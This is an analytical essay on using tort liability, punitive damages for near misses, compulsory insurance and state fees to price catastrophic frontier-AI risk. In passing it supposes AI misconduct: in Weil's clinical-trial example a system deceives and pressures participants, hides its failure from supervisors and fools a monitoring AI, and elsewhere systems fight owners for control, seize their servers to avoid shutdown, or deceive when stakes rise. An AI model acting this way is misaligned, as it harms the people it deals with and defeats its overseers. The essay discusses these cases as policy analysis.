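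*Bestfoods* gives some reason to think liability could influence frontier AI developers, since parent companies responded when the amount they might owe for rare and expensive failures changed. But the response came mainly from parents that were close to financial distress or already had environmental liabilities, so the richest developers might react less. Akey and Appel could measure the response only because a 1986 federal law, prompted partly by Bhopal, made plants publicly report their toxic releases each year. American law does not yet require AI developers to publish a comparable yearly count of their models' dangerous failures.

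## Charging for catastrophe through near misses

Courts cannot make a developer pay for a catastrophe that bankrupts it or closes the courts, but they can charge it for the risk beforehand, when a smaller accident happens. Weil (2024) proposes this in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. When an AI system does limited harm in a way that reveals a risk of much greater harm, its developer would pay for both the harm and the risk. A revised version of the paper is due in the *Oregon Law Review*. The plan's main elements are still strict liability, compulsory insurance and punitive damages, which Weil was due to present at Harvard in February 2026.

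### What Weil would change

Weil wants strict liability because courts ask narrow questions in negligence cases. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* gives the example of a driver who hits someone. The court asks whether the driver was speeding or texting, but not whether the trip was worth the risk or whether a smaller car would have been enough. Weil expects courts to ask whether an AI developer ran the usual tests, but not whether it should have released such a system at all. Under strict liability, the developer would pay for the harm even if it hadn't been negligent, so it would have to consider for itself whether to release the system.

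Weil would also let courts award punitive damages without proof of malice or recklessness, and would base the amount on the risk of harm too large for the developer to pay for. Courts would therefore need to estimate how much a developer could pay. In AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, a podcast interview, Weil says that the largest insurance policies currently cover about 10 billion dollars. Courts would start from a low figure like this and let a developer prove that it could pay more. Ordinary compensation would cover harm up to that limit, and punitive damages after near misses would cover the risk of harm above it.

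Weil also wants legislatures to make damages for a death include the value of the life to the person who lost it. In almost every American state, relatives can sue for what they lose and the estate can sue for what the person suffered before dying, but nobody can sue for the loss of the life itself. Read literally, these rules would set damages at zero for a quick and painless human extinction, because it would leave no grieving relatives and no medical bills. Weil doubts that any court would go that far.

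### The clinical trial

In Weil's main example, a company uses an AI system to run a clinical trial of a risky drug. The system can't recruit enough people honestly. Instead of telling its human supervisors, it deceives and pressures people into taking part, and fools a simpler AI system that monitors it. The drug makes the participants ill, and they sue. Nobody wanted the system to deceive people, and it was partly luck that it did so only to fill one drug trial. A system with larger goals might have behaved well until it had a chance to do far more damage.

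In Weil's figures, 100 participants each suffer 100,000 dollars of harm, so compensatory damages come to 10 million. The jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2 percent chance of a catastrophe that would cost 1 trillion dollars on average. The expected harm from that risk is

0.002 × 1 trillion dollars = 2 billion dollars

Each participant would therefore receive $20 million in punitive damages as well as $100,000 in compensation. A developer that foresaw these damages would expect to pay $2.01 billion, equal to society's expected loss. It would deploy the system only if doing so were worth more than that, and it would pay up to $1 billion for a precaution that halved the risk of catastrophe.

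This works only if the near miss is certain to happen and to end in a successful claim. If the chance of both is one in ten, a 2-billion-dollar award adds only 200 million dollars to the developer's expected costs. The award would have to be 20 billion dollars to have the intended effect, for the same reason that Shavell increases damages when some injurers escape suit. Many developers could not pay that much, so the insolvency problem returns. The table leaves out the 10 million dollars of compensation, which makes little difference.

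| Chance of a near miss and a successful claim | Punitive award needed | Expected payment by a developer with 5 billion dollars | Expected payment by a developer with 150 billion dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2 billion | 2 billion | 2 billion |
| 10% | 20 billion | 500 million | 2 billion |
| 1% | 200 billion | 50 million | 1.5 billion |

Even the poorer developer would have much more reason to be careful than it does now. If it could lose its 5 billion dollars only in a catastrophe, a 0.2 percent risk would mean an expected loss of 10 million. A one-in-ten chance of a ruinous near miss raises the expected loss to 500 million, fifty times as much. The scheme could therefore do a lot of good even if it charged for much less than the whole risk.

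According to Weil, the same ratio limits how much harm punitive damages can cover. If there are 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, they can cover harm up to 1,000 times the largest insurable sum. If there are only ten, Weil thinks punitive damages are unlikely to make developers guard against the most extreme risks.

The scheme can also charge in full only for small risks of extinction. At the American agencies' figure of 10 million dollars a life, the deaths of eight billion people would come to 80 quadrillion dollars, without counting future generations. A one-in-a-million chance of extinction would then add 80 billion dollars to the award, even if the near miss was certain to happen. The richest developers might be able to pay that, but nobody could pay the 80 trillion dollars for a one-in-a-thousand chance. Weil accepts that the award would be too large to collect if a system had,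 for example, a 50 percent chance of causing an existential catastrophe.

### The formula and elasticity

Weil, in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, gives a formula for the punitive damages, S, that each claimant should receive:

S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA)

N is the expected harm from catastrophes too large to collect damages for, which is $2 billion in the clinical trial. CP is the claimant's own compensatory damages. CT is the total collectable harm expected from the developer's conduct, so CP / CT is the claimant's share of that harm.

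If the injuries were certain, CT is 10 million dollars, each participant's share is 1 percent, and S is 20 million. If they had a one in ten chance of happening, CT is only 1 million, each participant's 100,000 dollars is 10 percent of it, and S is 200 million, so the 100 participants together receive 20 billion. This is the correction that the simpler calculation leaves out. But Weil also suggests that juries could calculate CT from the harm the system actually did, because its owner would probably withdraw it after such a failure. That would put CT back at 10 million dollars and the total award at 2 billion, and the developer would again expect to pay for only a tenth of the risk. Juries would have to estimate how likely the accident was beforehand to get the incentive right, which is harder than adding up the harm that occurred.

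The last part of the formula uses elasticity, which measures how much the precautions that prevent the small harm also reduce the risk of the large one. If measures that halve a claimant's expected injury also halve the risk of catastrophe, the elasticity is 1. If they cut that risk by only 10 percent, it is 0.2. EP is the elasticity for the claimant's injury, and EA is the average for all the collectable harms the system might cause.

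Suppose the trial system was as likely to injure patients by miscalculating doses as by deceiving them, and the expected harm from each was $10 million. Suppose also that preventing the deception would do a lot to prevent a catastrophe (elasticity 1), while fixing the arithmetic would do little (elasticity 0.2). With an average elasticity of 0.6, the formula assigns about $1.67 billion to the deceived patients and $330 million to those who received the wrong dose, so a deceived patient gets five times as much for the same injury.

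Elasticity affects only each claimant's share of the money, because the shares always add up to N. If a system's only likely accidents were dosing errors, EP and EA would both be 0.2, and the patients would still receive the full 2 billion dollars. That fits Weil's aim of making the developer pay for the whole risk. But a judge may struggle to see why a patient given the wrong dose should collect millions for a catastrophe that had almost nothing to do with the error.

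### Estimating a catastrophe that never happened

Weil suggests that expert witnesses could estimate N from tests of the model. For each kind of disaster, they would estimate the chance that the system was capable of causing it and the chance that a capable system would do so. If those chances were 5 percent and 4 percent, multiplying them would give the 0.2 percent in the example. Adding up the expected harm from every disaster examined would give a minimum for N, because the experts would probably miss some.

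The jury would have to estimate the risk as a reasonable developer would have seen it at the time of training or deployment. In Weil's written proposal, the accident can help experts decide which dangers to examine, but it should not change the probabilities they assign. Weil is less strict in the AXRP interview, saying that how a system failed can reveal what its developer should have known. Jurors will struggle to use the accident to identify dangers without letting it change their probability estimates, and hindsight bias will make this harder.

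Reasonable experts could also differ enormously on the chance of catastrophe. If the defense's expert put it at 0.002 percent instead of 0.2 percent, the punitive damages in the clinical trial would fall from 2 billion dollars to 20 million. Weil replies that any policy for reducing AI risk relies at least implicitly on an estimate of that risk. Weil also argues that juries don't need to be accurate as long as they don't consistently err in one direction, because a developer responds to the average award it expects.

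That second reply is sound only if the developer can pay the largest awards. Suppose the right award is 20 billion dollars and the developer has exactly that much. Half of juries would award 5 billion and half 35 billion, so the average award is correct. But the developer can pay at most 20 billion, so it would expect to pay only 12.5 billion on average after a near miss.

Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, expects juries' estimates to be ad hoc, to vary widely, and to leave out much of what experts know. Trout also doubts that such awards would make developers more careful, because the signal would be "very oblique and noisy". A developer would pay for one kind of accident because of its statistical connection with another kind that never happened. Trout suspects that companies might find good lawyers a safer investment than safety research. Trout would prefer the government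 to charge companies a fee based on the risk before they train a model.

Good lawyers make safety less valuable to a company, even though it can pay for both. If they halve its chance of losing in court, a precaution that would have saved a billion dollars in expected damages saves only 500 million. Most of the lawyers' bills also come after an accident, while the company has to pay for safety research now. In response to the complaint about the signal, Weil argues that a court doesn't need to tell developers which precautions to take, because they understand their own systems better. This is reasonable when developers know how to reduce the danger, but nobody yet knows how to reduce some dangers.

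### Hanson's foom liability

The economist Robin Hanson had already proposed extra damages for near misses in *Foom Liability* (2023). "Foom" is slang for a scenario in which an AI system improves itself very quickly, escapes its owners' control and kills everyone. Hanson was less worried about this than many people were, but wanted a policy that would help a lot if the risk was high and cost little if it was low. He argued that for every such disaster there are probably many similar incidents that stop short of disaster, for example because the system tries to hide its plans and fails.

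Under Hanson's proposal, developers would be strictly liable and would have to carry insurance. The damages would grow with the number of warning signs that contributed to the harm. Hanson lists eight:

- the system was improving itself
- it acted as an agent
- it could do a wide range of tasks
- it deceived people intentionally
- its owners monitored it negligently
- its values changed greatly
- it fought its owners for control of itself
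- it stole property that did not belong to its owners

With k for the number of signs present (Hanson writes N, which has a different meaning in Weil's formula), the damages are

D = (M + H) × F^k

H is the harm to the victims. M is a fixed amount that makes even a nearly harmless incident expensive, and F is a multiplier greater than 1. Hanson left both figures open for debate. If M is $2 million, F is 5, and the clinical trial shows three of the signs (agency, deception and negligent monitoring), the developer owes $12 million × 125, or $1.5 billion. This is close to Weil's figure but doesn't require estimating the chance of a catastrophe.

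However, the result depends heavily on each item in the list. The damages would fall to 300 million dollars if the jury decided that the monitoring was adequate, and rise to 7.5 billion if it counted the system's wide range of tasks as a fourth sign. Weil objects that the formula is arbitrary, that the signs don't all deserve equal weight, and that many of them are matters of degree. Juries would still have a lot of discretion, and the award would only loosely follow the actual risk.

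Weil's formula follows the risk more closely, but mostly by relying on numbers that nobody can yet measure well. Filan, who hosts AXRP, suggests a compromise: experts would design a simple rule that approximates the formula and leaves juries little discretion. Weil would welcome this and thinks a legislature could write such a rule into law, but says nobody yet knows how to design a good one.

Hanson and Weil agree that victims should not keep all the money. Hanson later proposed paying much of it to a wider group, and Weil would put some into a fund for AI safety. One practical reason is that people might be tempted to provoke an accident if they could collect $20 million for a $100,000 injury.

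### If there are few warnings

The scheme depends on near misses, and some dangers may not produce any. Trout thinks it may be hard to find smaller harms connected with those for which damages couldn't be collected. Filan is particularly worried about very capable AI systems, which might either behave well or do something terrible and get away with it.

Weil replies that few near misses need to occur, and in principle none, because developers respond to the ones they expect. Some systems might reveal themselves because they have a narrow goal and no reason to avoid being caught after achieving it. Others might try to take over and fail. For example, a system might defraud people online to raise money and seize control of its server before someone shuts it down. Weil concedes that some kinds of failure may give no such warning, and that liability would then not give developers enough reason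 to be careful. For those cases, Weil suggests that governments might need to approve models before release.

California alleges more than 80 incidents against OpenAI, which suggests that warnings are common for at least one kind of failure. But a near miss produces an award only if someone has an injury that the law recognizes and decides to sue, and it is uncertain whether even Hugging Face will meet both conditions after the July break-in. Weil's punitive damages would give victims a much stronger reason to sue, but they would not make an unrecognized loss a valid claim. Biological weapons could be an even harder case, because if someone used a model to try to make a pathogen and failed, there might be no injured person.

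Developers might also prevent the small accidents without making a catastrophe less likely, for example by training a system to avoid obvious lies while remaining willing to deceive people when more is at stake. Weil acknowledges this danger. The formula is meant to remove the benefit to developers by raising the award as near misses become rarer. If a developer lowers the chance of a near miss from 10 percent to 5 percent without making the catastrophe less likely, the award rises from 20 billion dollars to 40 billion and the expected payment stays at 2 billion. Weil notes that a developer could still escape punitive damages by eliminating the small accidents entirely.

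Insolvency makes this loophole much larger. A developer with 20 billion dollars could not pay the full 40-billion-dollar award, so lowering the chance of the award from 10 percent to 5 percent would cut its expected payment from 2 billion dollars to 1 billion. It would gain from spending up to a billion dollars on hiding the symptoms, even if the number of accidents stayed well above zero.

The proposal could also make developers more reluctant to investigate risks, a reluctance Ramakrishnan considers one of the perverse effects of liability. If a developer's own tests show a 0.2 percent chance of catastrophe, the claimants' lawyers can use that figure to ask for 2 billion dollars.

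### Malice, recklessness and the Constitution

Courts usually award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, so a developer that took ordinary precautions would seldom owe them. Weil argues that this requirement makes little economic sense, because compensation alone can be too small to deter a company that was merely careless or one that is strictly liable. The economists Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell made a similar argument decades ago. State courts could drop the requirement, but Weil does not expect them to, since they did not follow that earlier argument.

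Many people also think that punitive damages should express society's disapproval. On that view, punishing a developer for a catastrophe that never happened looks strange, especially if the developer was not at fault. When Filan asks about parallels in criminal law, Weil mentions attempted murder, for which courts impose longer sentences than for an assault that causes the same injury. The parallel is only partial, because attempted murder requires an intention to kill, and Weil wants developers to pay damages even when they intended no harm.

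The federal Constitution is a more serious obstacle, because state courts and legislatures cannot change it. The U.S. Supreme Court's *State Farm Mutual Automobile Insurance Co. v. Campbell* (2003) concerned an insurer that refused to settle claims over a fatal crash for $50,000, assured its customer that his assets were safe, and lost at trial. In a later suit, Utah's highest court approved $145 million in punitive damages on top of $1 million in compensation. It relied partly on testimony that State Farm would be punished for such conduct in at most one case in 50,000. Shavell would similarly increase damages for a defendant that usually escapes liability.

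The Supreme Court held that the award violated due process. It said that few punitive awards of more than nine times the compensation would be acceptable, and that when the compensation is substantial, the limit may be an equal amount. It gave no weight to the one-in-50,000 argument.

In Weil's example, the ratio of punitive to compensatory damages is 200 to 1. At 9 to 1, each participant would receive $900,000 in punitive damages, for a total of $90 million, or 4.5 percent of the $2 billion needed to charge for the risk. At 1 to 1, the total would be $10 million, or 0.5 percent.

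The Court left room for higher ratios when a particularly outrageous act causes only a small financial loss. In *TXO Production v. Alliance Resources* (1993), it had upheld punitive damages 526 times the actual loss, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done much more harm. This precedent helps Weil most because it lets a court consider harm that never happened.

But *Philip Morris USA v. Williams* (2007) ruled out much of that approach. A jury awarded a smoker's widow $821,000 in compensation and $79.5 million in punitive damages for the tobacco company's deceit. The Supreme Court ruled that a jury may not punish a company for injuring people outside the lawsuit, and that potential harm counts only if it threatened the claimant. Nearly all the harm in Weil's trillion-dollar catastrophe would have fallen on people other than the 100 participants. If the danger was human extinction,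 each participant could argue that their own life had been at risk, but could not ask for damages on behalf of everyone else.

The ruling still lets a jury treat conduct as more blameworthy because it endangered many people. Oregon's courts later upheld the same award on other grounds, and the Supreme Court left it in place in 2009. A ratio of almost 100 to 1 can therefore survive. But a tobacco company that knowingly deceived its customers is much easier to punish than a developer that tried to make its model safe.

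Trout lists the conflict with due process among the main objections to Weil's plan. Weil thinks legislation might reduce the conflict, because the Court is partly concerned with whether companies have fair notice of the penalties they face, and a statute would give them that notice. It is less clear that a statute would solve the problem of the ratio between punitive and compensatory damages, or get around the ban on punishing a company for harm to people who are not part of the lawsuit.

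American legislatures also almost always limit liability when they reform it, according to Weil, who says that some state legislators are afraid to oppose technology companies. Weil sees a better chance of expanding liability if lawmakers become worried enough to consider banning the most powerful models, because making developers pay for the risks they create would then look like the moderate option.

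## Insurance, liability caps and the state as backstop

Compulsory insurance requires a developer to buy a policy before it deploys a model, so it pays in advance for part of the harm it might do, whereas under punitive damages for near misses it pays for catastrophic risk only if a smaller accident happens first. An insurer can also inspect the developer, set conditions or refuse to sell it a policy, and a developer that no insurer will cover could not legally deploy. The law has to require the insurance because, as Shavell showed, a company that couldn't pay for a catastrophe has little reason to insure against one.

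### How a premium changes the decision

Ramakrishnan's developer has $5 billion and could cause a $200 billion catastrophe. Without insurance, it buys the basic safety regime and accepts a 1 percent risk of catastrophe. If it had to insure the full $200 billion at a premium equal to the insurer's expected loss, it would pay $2 billion under the basic regime and $200 million under the comprehensive one, which leaves a 0.1 percent risk. The comprehensive regime costs $190 million more but saves $1.8 billion in premiums, so the developer would buy it. A much smaller policy would also work. The developer could choose an intermediate regime, called advanced, which costs $150 million less than the comprehensive one but carries 0.4 percentage points more risk. The comprehensive regime is therefore the cheapest choice once the developer has more than $37.5 billion at stake ($150 million divided by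 0.4 percent), so $33 billion of insurance on top of its own $5 billion would be enough.

However, the insurer has to be able to tell safety regimes apart. If it charged the same premium whatever the developer did, a fully insured developer would gain nothing from caution and would not pay for any safety regime, which is worse than what it does uninsured. Economists call this moral hazard. Insurers limit it by leaving part of each loss with the customer, inspecting the customer's work, adjusting the premium, and refusing claims from customers who broke the policy's terms.

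*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) examines when these efforts outweigh the moral hazard. Insurance can make a company more careful only if something was making it too careless, such as a lack of assets, a race with competitors or overconfident founders. Trout finds several such problems at frontier developers. Insurers have little to add when a product injures its own customers, because customers can take their business elsewhere. They can do most about rare disasters that harm strangers, such as a model escaping during testing and committing major cybercrimes before anyone shuts it down. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells AI insurance, but the company did not fund the research.

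Insurance also helps when a developer underestimates its own risks, because the premium depends on the insurer's estimate, not the developer's. But insurers competing for the developer's business can suffer from the winner's curse too, since the one that most underestimates the danger will offer the lowest premium.

### What insurers need

To set a premium, an insurer has to estimate how often losses will happen and how large they will be. Michigan's fuel-tank insurers could do this because they had records of thousands of leaks. AI losses so far range from 812 Canadian dollars, for bad advice from an Air Canada chatbot, to Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement, and none was a catastrophe. According to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, the Geneva Association, an insurance think tank, assessed generative AI in 2025 against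 nine standard tests of insurability. Generative AI failed three outright, partly because of the size of the largest possible loss and partly because insurers know far less than their customers about how the customers use AI.

Nuclear insurers, like AI insurers, had few accidents to learn from. They studied how a reactor could fail and sent specialist engineers to inspect each plant. AI insurers could do the same, but engineers understand how a reactor melts down much better than anyone understands why a model deceives its users.

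Insurers also need losses that don't all happen at once. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1 percent chance per year of losing $10 million because of an AI model. It expects to pay $100 million a year. If the losses are independent, they will exceed a $200 million reserve less than once in 500 years. But if all the companies use the same model and one defect hits them all together, the insurer will pay nothing in most years and $10 billion about once a century. The expected cost is the same, but the insurer needs fifty times as much in reserve. If investors want 5 percent a year for providing the reserve, premiums have to bring in about $600 million a year instead of $110 million.

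Insuring the developers is harder still, because there are so few of them. Five developers that each ran a 0.5 percent yearly risk of a $200 billion catastrophe would together pay $5 billion a year if the insurer charged only its expected loss. The insurer would need forty years of these premiums to cover one catastrophe, so it would need a lot of outside capital from the first day. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes raising some of it through catastrophe bonds, which pay investors high interest but lose them their money if a specified disaster happens.

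Insurers and bondholders have no financial reason to charge for the risk of human extinction, because nobody would be left to collect from them.

### The market in 2026

Most business liability policies in force today do not mention AI, so they may cover it by default. Insurers are now trying to exclude it. The Insurance Services Office (ISO), which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026. According to *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026), the broadest removes general liability cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation. Another removes cover only for personal and advertising injury. The third removes bodily injury and property damage from the cover for a company's products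 and finished work.

According to CSIS, more than 60 insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026. They include Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb, Travelers, AIG and W.R. Berkley, and state regulators have approved more than 80 percent of requests. Insurers may not be using the exclusions they have had approved, and AIG said it had no current plans to. But in *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI*, Lucas (2026) reported in November that exclusions were spreading through general and professional liability policies and that most customers had not checked theirs. W.R. Berkley's wording excludes claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a defendant could lose its cover merely because a claimant alleges that AI was used. In July, ISO confirmed that it was also drafting exclusions for AI agents.

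A few insurers sell cover made for AI, but the sums are small. CSIS gives these examples:

| Insurer | What the policy covers | Maximum per customer |
|---|---|---|
| Armilla AI | Poor performance, false output and regulatory violations | $25 million |
| AIUC | AI agents that pass an audit against AIUC's own safety standard | $50 million |
| Munich Re | A model that misses an agreed level of accuracy | Not given |

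These policies mostly protect companies that use AI. Among developers, OpenAI reportedly arranged cover of up to $300 million through the broker Aon, although Semafor notes that sources disagreed about the amount. Even $300 million would pay for only 0.15 percent of a $200 billion catastrophe. Kevin Kalinich of Aon said the insurance industry does not yet have enough capacity to cover companies that provide frontier models.

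OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly considered setting up captives, which are insurers that a company owns and uses to insure itself. A captive helps a company put money aside, but it adds no outside capital unless it buys insurance of its own, and no outsider has to judge whether the developer is safe. Trout would therefore not let developers meet an insurance requirement with a pure captive.

The insurance scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey are more optimistic. They argued in May 2026 that existing policies already pay some AI claims and that a dedicated market will develop, as it did for cyberattacks. But the cyber market took about twenty years to mature, and it evidently grew large without making its customers much safer. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff conclude from its history that insurers competed on price, enforced their security requirements inconsistently, and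 may have encouraged extortion by reimbursing ransom payments.

Trout expects better results from requiring a few major developers to insure against catastrophes only, through a single specialised insurer. Ideally this would be a mutual, which its customers own. With no competitors, the insurer could insist on precautions without losing business, and it would keep the benefit of any safety research it paid for. However, the developers that owned a mutual would all want low premiums, so they would have reason to tolerate risks they shared, even if they were strict with a member that was more careless than the rest.

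### Nuclear power

In the 1950s private insurers would not fully cover commercial nuclear reactors either. Congress responded in 1957 with the Price-Anderson Act, which caps what the industry has to pay after an accident and divides the funding into layers. The table uses 2025 figures from the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025).

| Layer | Who pays | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
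| First | The insurers of the site where the accident happened | $500 million |
| Second | All 95 reactors in the scheme, up to $158 million each | $15 billion |
| Surcharge | The same reactors, up to 5 percent more each | $750 million |
| Above the cap | Whoever Congress decides should pay | No fixed sum |

The cap is about $16.3 billion per accident. A single pool of companies, American Nuclear Insurers, sells every site its $500 million of insurance, which is a lifetime limit for the site, according to the pool's *Insurance* page. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* puts the average annual premium for a site with one reactor at about $1.1 million in 2025. At that price, ignoring smaller claims and expenses, insurers would break even if a site used up its whole $500 million about once in 450 years.

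The Act also channels claims to the reactor's owner, who must pay for the public's losses even if a supplier's faulty part caused the accident. Victims therefore do not have to work out which of many companies was careless, and suppliers do not each need their own nuclear insurance. After a severe release of radiation, the owner must also give up most of its legal defenses. Other American property and liability policies exclude nuclear accidents.

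AI companies use contracts to limit their liability to customers. OpenAI's standard business terms cap its liability to a customer at the fees that customer paid in the previous twelve months, with an exception for some intellectual property claims. An injured person who hasn't signed those terms can still sue OpenAI. But a business that pays compensation for harm caused by OpenAI's model may recover very little from OpenAI.

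Price-Anderson compensated people quickly in its one major test, the 1979 Three Mile Island accident in Pennsylvania. During the accident, insurance adjusters advanced living expenses to families who had left their homes. The insurers eventually paid about $71 million, including legal costs, but the last lawsuit did not end until 2003.

No accident has reached the second layer, so nobody knows how well it would work. Reactor owners would pay it in installments of at most $24.7 million a year for each reactor, so victims could wait more than six years for the full amount. The money might also run out. The 2011 Fukushima disaster, which involved three reactors, did more than $90 billion of damage. The American cap for a similar accident would be $47.8 billion, and Congress would have to decide whether taxpayers should cover any of the rest. Critics call the cap a subsidy because the industry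 does not pay to insure the worst accidents.

Owners also pay in advance for less of the coverage than the scheme's total suggests. Their premiums cover only the first $500 million, about 3 percent of the cap. They pay for the second layer after an accident, and the government charges them nothing beforehand for the risk above the cap.

### Trout's lessons and Weil's objection

*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposes a similar system for AI. Frontier developers would be strictly liable for events that cause a catastrophe or easily could have, and nobody else would be liable to the victims. Developers would have to carry insurance, and the law would cap what they owe. Trout expects the insurers to inspect developers, study how disasters could happen, fund safety research and lobby for stricter regulation, because they would be paying for accidents and would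 have little or no competition.

Trout supports this with the record of nuclear power. American Nuclear Insurers inspects plants and makes recommendations to their owners. A separate mutual, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, requires its members to join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, through which the industry regulates itself. When one company ignored the institute's warnings, the institute shared them with the company's board and the federal regulator, and the chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs. The case shows that an industry body can force change at a dangerous company, but it is weaker evidence for insurance, because nuclear operators also face a powerful regulator that can close their plants, and they know that one bad accident could turn the public against all of them.

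Weil rejects the nuclear model for AI because it caps liability. Regulators know how to make a reactor safe, so they can prevent most disasters even if the owner would not pay for the worst ones. Nobody knows how to write rules that would make a very capable AI system safe, so Weil wants developers or their insurers to bear the risk of the largest disasters. In Weil's view, a cap makes sense only if the main purpose of liability is to compensate victims.

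A developer that could pay $800 billion and runs a 1 percent risk of doing that much harm would save $4 billion in expected damages by halving the risk. If its liability were capped at $200 billion, it would save only $1 billion, so it would no longer spend $2 billion on a precaution that halved the risk. The cap would also remove any reason to make a disaster smaller unless the harm could be brought below $200 billion.

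Trout replies that bankruptcy already caps what a company can pay, and that a legal cap well above its assets would be an improvement if insurance covered the difference. Trout also thinks raising the cap far above about $200 billion would make developers do less without making them more careful. But Anthropic's market value is now many times that, so a $200 billion cap could protect money that victims could otherwise collect.

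Trout's other main argument is that unlimited liability would make insurance too expensive. But a legislature can cap the amount of insurance it requires without capping liability. American states do this with cars, requiring drivers to buy a minimum amount of insurance and leaving them liable for any damage above it. The same rule for AI would protect insurers from unlimited claims while keeping a rich developer's own assets at risk. Weil would increase the required amount with a model's dangerous capabilities. Developers that could not find an affordable policy would have to persuade investors to put up the money instead, or not deploy the model.

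A layered scheme could also leave the government with only the very largest losses. CSIS describes a July 2026 report by people from insurers, AI developers and research groups, who suggested about $500 million of private insurance, an industry fund in the low tens of billions, and federal money above that. The law would need to define precisely which events qualify. After the NotPetya cyberattack of 2017, the drug company Merck and its insurers fought until 2024 over whether an exclusion for acts of war applied to about $1.4 billion of losses. A reactor accident happens at a known site, but a faulty model could cause losses at thousands of companies, and each might have to prove that the model caused its losses.

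### The state as insurer of last resort

For risks too large for any insurer, Trout would have developers pay the government a fee before each large training run. The government would take on the cost of a catastrophe, and the fee would reflect the chance of one. If a run carried a 0.2 percent chance of a $1 trillion disaster, the fee would be $2 billion. Unlike damages for a near miss, this fee would not depend on an accident or a lawsuit. It could even cover the risk of extinction, since the government would collect it before any harm occurred. A developer that could not pay the fee would not go ahead with the training run.

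Someone still has to estimate the risk. Trout would survey experts every year, including the developers' own, and pay them for their answers using a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum. Each expert gives an estimate and also predicts how common each answer will be. An answer earns more if it turns out to be more common than people predicted. In the simplest version, its score is

log(actual share / predicted share)

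If 30 percent of experts choose "more than 1 percent" and the typical prediction was 15 percent, that answer scores log 2, or about 0.69. An answer chosen half as often as predicted scores about −0.69. People who hold an opinion tend to think it is more common than people who don't hold it do, so each expert should expect to score best by answering honestly, provided most of the others are honest too.

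Developers would still have a reason to understate the risk, because a lower estimate means a lower fee. Trout suggests that the government ignore a developer's answers when calculating that developer's fee. Each developer could then affect only its competitors' fees, which it would be happy to see rise. But developers could all save money by agreeing to give low estimates, so Trout would fine collusion, reward whistleblowers and make sure independent experts greatly outnumbered developers.

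Besides being open to collusion, the scoring method rewards opinions that are surprisingly common, whether or not they are true. If most experts overlook the same danger, they will all be paid for overlooking it. Trout accepts that the method needs more testing.

The fee could also lead to free riding. In Trout's sample survey question, experts estimate how likely a disaster is for a model trained with a given amount of computing power. If the fee depended only on such estimates, a developer that spent $100 million making its own model safer would pay almost the same as before, and any reduction would help its rivals just as much. Trout makes a similar criticism of the fees the government once charged nuclear plants, which depended on a plant's maximum power and so gave its owner no reason to run it more carefully. To prevent free riding, the experts would have to judge each developer's precautions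 separately, and most of them would not know enough to do so.

Trout would spend the fees partly on safety research, using a formula called quadratic financing that favors projects with many supporters. A project receives the square of the sum of the square roots of its contributions. If four developers each give $1 million, it receives

(1 + 1 + 1 + 1)² = $16 million

and the government pays $12 million of that. If one developer gives $4 million alone, the government adds nothing. This encourages developers to support research that helps all of them, but it also rewards cheating. A developer that secretly divided its $4 million among four front companies would get the extra $12 million, so the government would have to check who was really contributing.

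### Making developers answer for each other

Friedman proposes making the industry the backstop. If a frontier developer caused a catastrophe it could not fully pay for, the other developers would have to pay the rest. Many American states already use a similar arrangement when an insurance company fails. Each developer's share would depend on its level of risk, which officials would estimate from figures such as its computing power, the size of its models and its revenue from AI.

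Suppose five developers can each pay $500 billion, and one does $1 trillion of harm. It would pay $500 billion, and the other four would pay $125 billion each if their shares were equal. Victims would receive twice as much as they would from that company alone. The other four would also have a reason to watch their rival beforehand, because a 1 percent risk of such a disaster would give each of them an expected loss of $1.25 billion. Friedman hopes they would respond by agreeing on safety standards, auditing one another and sharing safety tools. Their engineers would probably notice a dangerous shortcut sooner than a government inspector would.

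Such an arrangement might encourage a developer to take more risks, since others would pay for part of the damage. Friedman's main answer is that the others should start paying only once the responsible developer has run out of money, so that it has as much to lose as it does now. Friedman also considers having them pay earlier, perhaps as loans, in case it is better to keep a particular developer in business.

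Free riding is a more serious difficulty. Suppose an inspection program costing $1 billion would halve the rival's risk. Each of the other four developers would save $625 million in expected payments, so none would pay for the program alone, although together they would save $2.5 billion. They would have to agree to share the cost, and each would prefer to let the others pay. The plan would also do little to slow the race. In the earlier example, a developer expected to lose $250 billion by being careful, far more than the $1.25 billion at stake here.

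Developers that cooperate on safety might also cooperate in ways that harm the public. Friedman suggests an explicit exemption from antitrust law for safety agreements, but developers could use safety meetings to delay competing products or keep out small companies whose accidents they would have to pay for. Shared liability would also give developers less reason to expose a rival's mistakes, because a successful claim against that rival could cost them billions. This could make it harder for claimants to find helpful witnesses. Friedman acknowledges that the plan has little effect if courts rarely hold developers liable.

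Finally, an AI catastrophe could hurt the whole industry, so the other developers might be unable to pay victims. If each of the other four developers lost 80 percent of its value, it would have $100 billion left to pay a $125 billion bill. Nuclear operators also depend on one another, but their individual payments are much smaller, and many could keep selling electricity after an accident elsewhere. It would be safer for a developer to set money aside before a catastrophe, while it could still raise the money by selling shares.

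## Liability compared with rules set in advance

Insurance premiums, fees and shared liability all put a price on risk and leave the developer to choose its own precautions. A legislature can instead choose the precautions. It could, for example, require developers to test every model for dangerous capabilities before release, and fine any that don't, even if nobody gets hurt. Economists often compare the two approaches using four factors from Shavell's *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984): who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for all the harm, whether the injurer might escape suit, and what each system costs to run.

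### Shavell's test applied to frontier AI

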